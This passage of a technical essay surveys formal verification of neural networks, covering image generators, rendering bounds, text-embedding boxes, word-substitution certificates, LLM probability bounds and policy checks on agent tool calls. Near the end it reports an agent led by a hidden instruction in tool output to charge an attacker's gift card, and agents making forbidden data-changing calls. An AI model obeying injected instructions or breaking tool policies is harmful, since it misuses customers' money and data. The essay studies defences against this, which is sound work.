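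Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. The analysis then resembles the forward analysis of HorizontalCAS. The space of p and θ was divided into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high. For each cell, the solver computed the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause, rather than a list of possible advisories.

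An aircraft with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway from any starting position on it. The analysis is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near an edge and points away from the centre, because it probably has no time to turn back. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there.

These guarantees cover only generated images, so the team measured how far each training image lies from the nearest image the generator can produce. Changing one pixel from black to white counts as a distance of 1. Using this measure, the team found that one version of the generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes. A proof with that version would have covered a runway without a dashed centreline. It might well have been easier to obtain, because a generator that produces fewer images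 leaves less to prove.

The measure is also limited because it compares the generator with the training images rather than the real world. Those images all came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway. Other weather and times of day were left for future work.

The bounds on z₁ and z₂ are also harder to defend than those on p and θ, because an engineer can judge the final limits of ±0.8 only by looking at images. In training, both numbers ran from −1 to 1. After the first verification results, the researchers noticed that values near the ends often gave images with odd artefacts, so they narrowed the range, which removed 36% of the possible pairs. This may have been the right decision, and the distances to the training images hardly changed.

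### Camera geometry written into the network

A trained generator is not guaranteed to produce the images a camera would see. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) avoid training by writing the geometry of an ideal pinhole camera as a ReLU network whose weights they calculate by hand. The camera is on a landing aircraft and produces black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels that show the two edge lines of the runway.

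A pixel is white if a runway line passes through it. The network checks this by testing whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides, and a few ReLUs can do each test exactly. But an object twice as far away looks half as big, so computing where the line appears in the image requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image. This moves the division out of the network and into the equations of motion.

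Each such description corresponds to one state of the aircraft, so the inputs still have a physical meaning, but their bounds are now in pixels. Because of perspective, a box one pixel wide covers a much longer stretch of the approach when the runway is far away than when it is near. The box also has slanted or curved sides when converted back to metres, much as a box in distance and bearing becomes a slice of a ring on a map.

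The researchers divided the inputs into 16³ = 4,096 boxes. From the equations of motion, they calculated how much the controller's output may vary within a box without leading the aircraft into an unsafe state. A solver then checked the combined network against that limit. They report that the controller is safe. Each box took 76 seconds on average, so checking all of them at that rate would take about three and a half days.

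The camera model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway line, or 17,408 for one line at this resolution. The controller has 256 ReLUs, and an ACAS Xu network has 300. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image would need 68 million per line.

Within its assumptions, this R is exact, which no trained generator can match. But it draws only two lines, with no grass, cloud, shadow or worn paint, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry say that the method cannot include noise in the image. In this model, the aircraft also flies at constant speed and always points towards the runway.

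### Rendering from a range of camera poses

Computer graphics can supply much richer scenes. A **Gaussian splat** scene consists of many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a program fits to photographs of a real place. To draw an image, the program projects the blobs onto the image plane and blends their colours, with nearer blobs covering those behind them. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) carries out these steps for a whole range of camera poses at once by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. This gives each pixel a range that contains its colour in every image taken from those poses.

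Blending is a problem because two blobs may swap places in depth as the camera moves. If the program allows for every order separately, several differently coloured blobs can all count as the one in front, and the bound may turn white where no single image is white. The researchers rewrote the blending formula so that it compares the blobs in pairs and needs no sorted list. Their method handles changes in both camera position and angle, whereas an earlier method for scenes made of triangles handled position but not angle.

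The bounds are valid but often wide. In an airport scene with 878,217 blobs, the team let the camera turn by up to 0.001 radians (0.06 degrees) about one axis. Computing the bounds for a 160 by 160 pixel image took 20 minutes. The average gap between the upper and lower colour was 0.40, where 1.73 would mean nothing is known about a pixel. In random samples from the same range of rotations, the colours differed by only 0.02.

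One cause is a familiar fault, because independent bounds on each pixel form a pixel box again. In the edge example, let the edge move by up to two pixels. The fifth and sixth pixels can each be black or white, so the box allows a white fifth pixel next to a black sixth one:

(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1).

This row has a stray white dot, which no position of the edge would produce. Splitting the range into moves of 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 pixels removes it but requires a second computation.

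Later in 2025, the same group (Ji, Li and colleagues, *Abstract Rendering*) extended the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store a scene in a neural network that gives the colour and opacity at each point. They also passed the resulting bounds on to image classifiers. In their main experiment, a camera circles an object, and the classifier has to name it correctly from every direction. They divided the circle into small intervals and counted those on which they had proved the classifier correct.

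| Object and scene type | Correct in random samples | Proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, Gaussian splats | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Car, Gaussian splats | 96.3% | 76.7% |
| Truck, Gaussian splats | 71.8% | 31.9% |
| Airplane, NeRF | 25.6% | 22.8% |
| Car, NeRF | 75.9% | 42.1% |

The true share lies between the two columns, because random samples can miss a failure and loose bounds can prevent a proof. For the airplane in the first row, the researchers divided the circle into 62,832 intervals of 0.0001 radians, each equal to about 4 millimetres of camera movement at a distance of 40 metres. Covering the whole circle took 19 hours. Classifiers did best where the camera saw the object's most distinctive side, such as an airplane's profile.

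They also tested networks that locate an object or estimate its position. For the airplane made of splats, the solver proved that a detector would find it in 51.4% of the intervals, compared with 81.5% in random samples. The solver proved that a position estimate would be within 20% of the truth in 23.3% of the intervals, compared with 52.4% in random samples.

The variables in these boxes are as easy to interpret as bearing and distance. They can also describe changes to the scene. Li and colleagues moved two trees by a metre in one test and changed their colour in another, which gives an engineer more bounds to read and dispute. But Ji and colleagues state that the analysis is correct only if the reconstruction matches reality. For example, a splat scene built from photographs taken on a dry day contains no puddles, so a proof over every camera angle does not cover the same scene with puddles.

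### Counterexamples that look like nothing

Most of the images a solver can find in the full pixel box are noise. Toledo and colleagues report that, in earlier studies, most of the images that automatic test generators produced were unlike the data the network was built for. They consider faults on such images false reports that waste investigators' time.

To avoid such reports, Toledo and colleagues restrict the search to realistic images. They train a **variational autoencoder**, which is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. They then place the decoder in front of the network under test, so the solver searches over values of these numbers, each between −c and c.

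They tried this with seven tools, 93 image models and two networks, one that classifies clothing and one that controls a drone from camera images. The counterexamples were much more like real data, both to the eye and on standard measures of similarity. One measure was how well an autoencoder could rebuild an image, since it tends to distort images unlike those it was trained on. This measure may favour images that an autoencoder produced.

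The bound c is meant to set how much of the data a proof covers. Toledo and colleagues say that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, which is the figure for a single number within five standard deviations. If the list has 20 numbers, a ball of radius 5 holds only about 80% of the distribution. The solver uses the cube around that ball, which holds more than 99.99%. But the corners of the cube are 22 units from the centre, while a typical image lies about 4.5 units away. The decoder was not trained on points that far out, so a counterexample from a corner may again not look like a real image.

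*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) addresses this with a **flow model**, a network that converts random numbers into images and can also run backwards. The model stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so images have the same order of likelihood as the numbers they come from. The most likely images, up to any chosen share of the total probability, therefore correspond exactly to a simple region around the centre of the space of random numbers. If the random numbers are drawn from a suitable distribution, that region has flat sides, so a solver can use it as its domain.

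One test required a digit classifier to be confident whenever it answered 0 or 9. The solver's counterexamples were meaningless noise without the flow model, but with it they fell within the range of typical digits, where a developer can learn something about the classifier from its lack of confidence.

A flow model can run backwards only because it has as many input numbers as the image has pixels, and none of these numbers stands for a named quantity. The model therefore excludes noise but gives the engineer no bounds to interpret. The share of probability is also calculated from the distribution the model learned. A domain that holds the most typical 99% of images leaves out the rarest 1%, which may include the images that matter most for safety.

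*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) accepts that tests guided by a model of the data find more meaningful faults, but argues that they still cannot guarantee safety. Proofs over a learned model face a similar objection. Toledo and colleagues explain that a proof needs a model that includes every real image, while a search for genuine counterexamples needs one that includes only real images. Of the usual generators, GANs tend to produce sharp images but miss some kinds entirely, while autoencoders cover more kinds but blur them. Neither is guaranteed to include every real image or to exclude unrealistic ones.

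## Why does the method fail for text, and what replaces it?

A language network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and represents each token by its number on that list. The numbers are only labels. If "left" were token 500 and "lemon" token 501, nothing would lie between them, and a bound from 400 to 600 would include 201 unrelated tokens.

The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Words with similar uses tend to get similar lists. Some models produce a single embedding for a whole sentence. Embeddings are made of real numbers, so a solver can work on a box of them. But their coordinates have no names or units, and almost no point in such a box is the embedding of a sentence. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 words, but that number is finite, so their embeddings take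 up none of the box's volume.

### Two opposite sentences in one box

As an invented example, take embeddings with two coordinates and a classifier that decides whether a sentence allows alcohol with a medicine.

| Sentence | Embedding | Largest difference from the first | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can drink alcohol with these tablets. | (0.62, 0.35) | 0 | allowed |
| You cannot drink alcohol with these tablets. | (0.65, 0.31) | 0.04 | forbidden |
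| A glass of wine is fine with this medicine. | (0.50, 0.44) | 0.12 | allowed |

A box of radius 0.15 around the first sentence contains all three. The usual robustness property requires the label "allowed" throughout the box, so it is true only if the classifier mislabels the second sentence. Retraining a correct classifier until it passes verification would therefore introduce a dangerous error.

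With a radius of 0.03, the box contains neither of the other sentences. A proof covers infinitely many points, but the centre is the only one known to correspond to a sentence, and a single run of the classifier could have checked it. No radius includes the third sentence but excludes the second.

Real embeddings have the same fault. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Eight of nine models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. For one model, the similarities were 0.96 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase. If the embeddings have length 1, these correspond to distances of 0.28 and 0.49. A box of radius 0.49 around the original sentence's embedding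 is then certain to contain both the paraphrase and the negation.

This example is worse than average. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as very similar, Cao found the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases. Long sentences make the problem worse, because one "not" changes little of the text. For a long sentence about research grants, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 after the harmless insertion of "very well" and 0.98 after a negation.

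### Boxes built from rephrased sentences

A box can extend further in some directions than in others. In the invented example, the smallest box around the first and third sentences runs from 0.50 to 0.62 in the first coordinate and from 0.35 to 0.44 in the second, which leaves out the negation.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, built boxes on this principle for two classifiers. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that a chatbot can disclose what it is. The other recognises medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. The method works as follows:

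1. Take a training sentence from the class that the classifier must recognise.
2. Generate variants of it by adding typing errors, by dropping, repeating or reordering words, or by having a language model rephrase it.
3. Convert the sentence and its variants into embeddings, which reach the classifier as 30 numbers each.
4. Rotate the coordinate axes to fit the data more tightly, then take the smallest and largest value along each axis as the bounds of the box.
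5. Use a solver to check whether the classifier gives the required label everywhere in the box.

The proof covers only the small classifier, not the model that produces the embeddings. Casadio and colleagues say the best solver can handle networks with at most tens of millions of parameters, while BERT, a small language model by current standards, has 110 million.

They also generated 144,500 new variants of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical ones, and measured how many fall inside the boxes. The table gives the results for a classifier without special training and the solver ERAN, which only computes bounds.

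| Boxes | Robot: boxes proved | Robot: new sentences inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude other sentences | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| Radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Built from variants of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

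The smallest boxes have the highest proof rate, but the medical ones contain only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Boxes built from variants have a higher proof rate than equal-sided boxes of radius 0.05 and contain more of the new sentences. The "inside" columns count all boxes, including those ERAN did not prove, so the 47.67% for robot questions is not the share with a guarantee. Marabou, a complete solver, raised the share of variant boxes proved to 11.69% for robot questions and 61.57% for medical ones.

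For text, a box's volume is an even worse guide to how many real inputs fall inside it than it was for ACAS Xu. The robot boxes built from variants fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the smallest box around the training data, yet they contain nearly half of the new sentences.

In later experiments, the team trained the classifiers on difficult points inside the boxes and dropped variants whose embeddings were too far from the original's. The best medical classifier was verified on 73.47% of its boxes, and these verified boxes contained 70.6% of 15,530 variants. For robot questions, the figures were 21.89% and 21.65% of 44,013. However, in both cases the team tested exactly as many variants as it had generated to build the boxes. If they are the same sentences, the second figure in each pair mostly repeats the first and is little evidence about unseen text. In any case, machine-made variants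 of training sentences are not a sample of what users will type.

Casadio and colleagues also looked for sentences of the wrong class inside the boxes. For the best robot classifier, 3 of the 3,400 boxes contained one, such as "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". None of the 989 medical boxes contained any. These low rates are encouraging, but neither task tests the problem with opposites very hard. In the robot task, "Are you a robot?" and "Are you not a robot?" call for the same disclosure, and the team left negated variants out of the medical data because their labels would have been ambiguous.

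The variants can also have the wrong label. Two people checked 50 robot questions that a language model had rephrased. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. A box built from such a variant contains a sentence of the wrong class.

### No way back from a point to a sentence

The embedding gap is a mismatch between regions of a text embedding space and the sentences they are supposed to represent. An ACAS Xu input always converts back into an encounter, and a point in a pixel box can at least be displayed as an image. But most points in an embedding box correspond to no sentence, so nobody can judge whether a counterexample at such a point matters.

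Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, ran into this problem with guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content. They passed 10,000 toxic prompts through each of three classifiers and drew boxes around the resulting vectors in the last layer before the score. From there, the score depends only on a weighted sum,

z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b,

so the worst point in the box has each xᵢ at its lower bound if wᵢ is positive and at its upper bound if wᵢ is negative. One evaluation at that corner settles the question without a solver. Every configuration of boxes had a counterexample, on all three classifiers, and the researchers could not turn any of them back into a prompt.

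Some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds for blocking, which confirms that the classifiers have real faults. But a box that contains a misclassified prompt must fail verification, so running the prompts through the classifier would have revealed the same faults.

The large number of coordinates also makes a box miss many new prompts. For the largest classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, a single box around 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing. A new prompt falls outside the box if it sets a new minimum or maximum in any coordinate, and the chance of that is 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. This layer of the model has 4,096 coordinates, so if they were independent, only about 44% of new prompts from the same source would fall inside. With 30 coordinates, more than 99% would.

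### Finite lists of allowed words

Another approach defines the domain as a set of actual texts. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives each word in a text a short list of permitted replacements. The domain contains every text formed by choosing one entry at each position. Like an input box, it lets each position vary independently, but every member is a sequence of real words. If three words have three, two and two options, the domain contains 12 texts. For film reviews, the median domain size was 10³¹ texts.

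No program can run the network on that many texts, so the method still uses boxes, but only to compute bounds. At each position it draws the smallest box around the embeddings of the permitted words, then calculates the range of possible values in each layer of the network. These boxes contain many points that match no word, which can prevent a proof. Any proof the method does find holds for every text in the domain.

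The team trained networks to keep these bounds tight. The best one provably classified 74.2% of 1,000 film reviews correctly under every permitted substitution. When the team searched for harmful substitutions, the network still classified 75.0% correctly, so the true figure is between the two. With ordinary training, the same type of network scored 0.1% and 7.9% on these two measures. Training for tight bounds lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews from 89% to 81%.

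*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies similar bounds to swapped characters and synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that these bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers and are too loose to use on BERT.

A list of allowed substitutions is a guess about which words can be swapped without changing the meaning. Jia and colleagues used embeddings adjusted to keep opposites apart to find up to eight near neighbours of each word, and a language model to reject replacements that made a text implausible. When they followed the links from neighbour to neighbour, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Their method avoids this drift by letting each word be replaced only once, but each replacement still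 depends on a judgement that a small change in meaning doesn't matter.

Whether a word substitution matters depends on the task. Replacing "good" with "best" rarely changes whether a review is favourable, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. The lists of permitted replacements also leave out most of the ways people rephrase text. Nearly half of the vocabulary had no permitted replacement, and the domain excludes inserted words, deleted words and new sentence structures.

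### Which inputs do guarantees for large language models cover?

Recent guarantees for large language models cover variants of one text, a single prompt, or prompts drawn at random from a stated source, but none covers everything a user might type.

*CluCERT* (2025) extends word-substitution guarantees to large language models through randomized smoothing. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, a limited number of substitutions cannot change the answer. The guarantee covers only substitutions in that one text, and it applies to the voting system rather than a single run of the model. Because it relies on random samples, it holds with high confidence, not certainty.

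*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a language model's response to one specific tokenized prompt satisfies a given rule. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every partial reply. Suppose the reply "Yes" has probability 0.7 and satisfies the rule, "No" has 0.2 and breaks it, and the remaining 0.1 belongs to unfinished replies. The probability of a satisfactory response is then between 0.7 and 0.8. BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished replies first, and each extension can only narrow the range. Changing one word of the prompt requires a new calculation. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also works from a fixed prompt, bounding the probability of harmful output.

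*Lumos* (2025) is a programming language for describing a large collection of prompts as a graph, from which a program draws random samples. The resulting certificate covers the system's behavior over that distribution of prompts. It does not rule out a failure on a particular prompt or apply to prompts that the graph cannot produce.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) also gives a guarantee over a distribution, for models that judge the output of other models. The distribution may include attempts to get around safety training, but the guarantee holds only while the source of prompts, the model that generates the answers and its decoding settings stay the same. If any of them changes, someone has to label a new sample and recompute the bound, and attackers can change the distribution without warning by inventing a new kind of prompt.

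### Forms and tool calls

A form with fixed fields can give the input named variables again. Suppose a language model receives only a patient's age, from 1 to 100, and one of 50 doses. There are then 5,000 possible inputs, so a program can run the model on each one, much as the input-quantization method does for ACAS Xu. If the model picks its words at random, the program can instead bound the probability of a bad answer for each input. Adding a free-text field for "other remarks" would create too many possible inputs to check this way.

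A language model's output can also have named variables. When the model acts as an agent, it uses tool calls, which are structured requests to other software with named fields such as an account, an amount and a date. A tool call meets two of the four conditions that ACAS Xu meets, because its fields have names and a written policy can state which values are acceptable.

*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's plan before any of it runs. For every tool call in the plan, the tool Dafny tries to prove

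Σ(s) and g together imply P(v),

where Σ(s) is what the earlier steps have established, g is the condition under which the plan makes the call, and P(v) is the tool's requirement on the values v in the fields. Suppose a tool may cancel only bookings that are at most 24 hours old, and an earlier step has looked up the age h. If the plan cancels when h ≤ 24, the requirement follows. If it cancels when h ≤ 48, the proof fails, and h = 36 is a counterexample that anyone can understand.

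Soteria also proves that, if each tool behaves as described, the plan cannot get stuck and every possible run of it obeys the policy. The proof does not show that the plan does what the user asked for.

Other systems check each tool call as the agent makes it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a verifier between the model and its tools, with the policy written in the proof language Lean. In one example, a hidden instruction in a tool's output leads an agent to charge an attacker's gift card. The verifier blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the charge and the card is not on the account. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without the verifier made at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it made none. The share of tasks completed did not change significantly.

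Such violations are common without a check. *NOMOS* (Yu, 2026), which compiles written policies into similar checks, tested a 26-billion-parameter agent without them. Even on a lenient reading of the policy, 36.8% of the agent's calls that would change stored data broke the rules.

These checks cover every prompt, including ones nobody has thought of, because they don't depend on how the model arrived at the call. But they prove nothing about the model, and they apply only to the fields named in the policy. For a tool that sends email, a rule can restrict the recipient to addresses on the account, but the body is still free text.

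The source of each value matters too. If the model fills in a field called "customer confirmed", a rule that requires this field to be true checks only the model's claim that the customer confirmed. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) tested this on engineering and science problems. When the model could supply the quantity to be certified, the system certified some physically impossible designs. When the software calculated that quantity from fixed inputs, the system issued no false certificates with either of the two models tested.

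The model must also use the interface. Gemini obtained certificates for 44 of 50 achievable designs, and the weaker Llama 3.3 70B for 33. In most of the additional failures, Llama received the software's correction but repeated the right value in prose instead of sending a new tool call, so the software had nothing to check.
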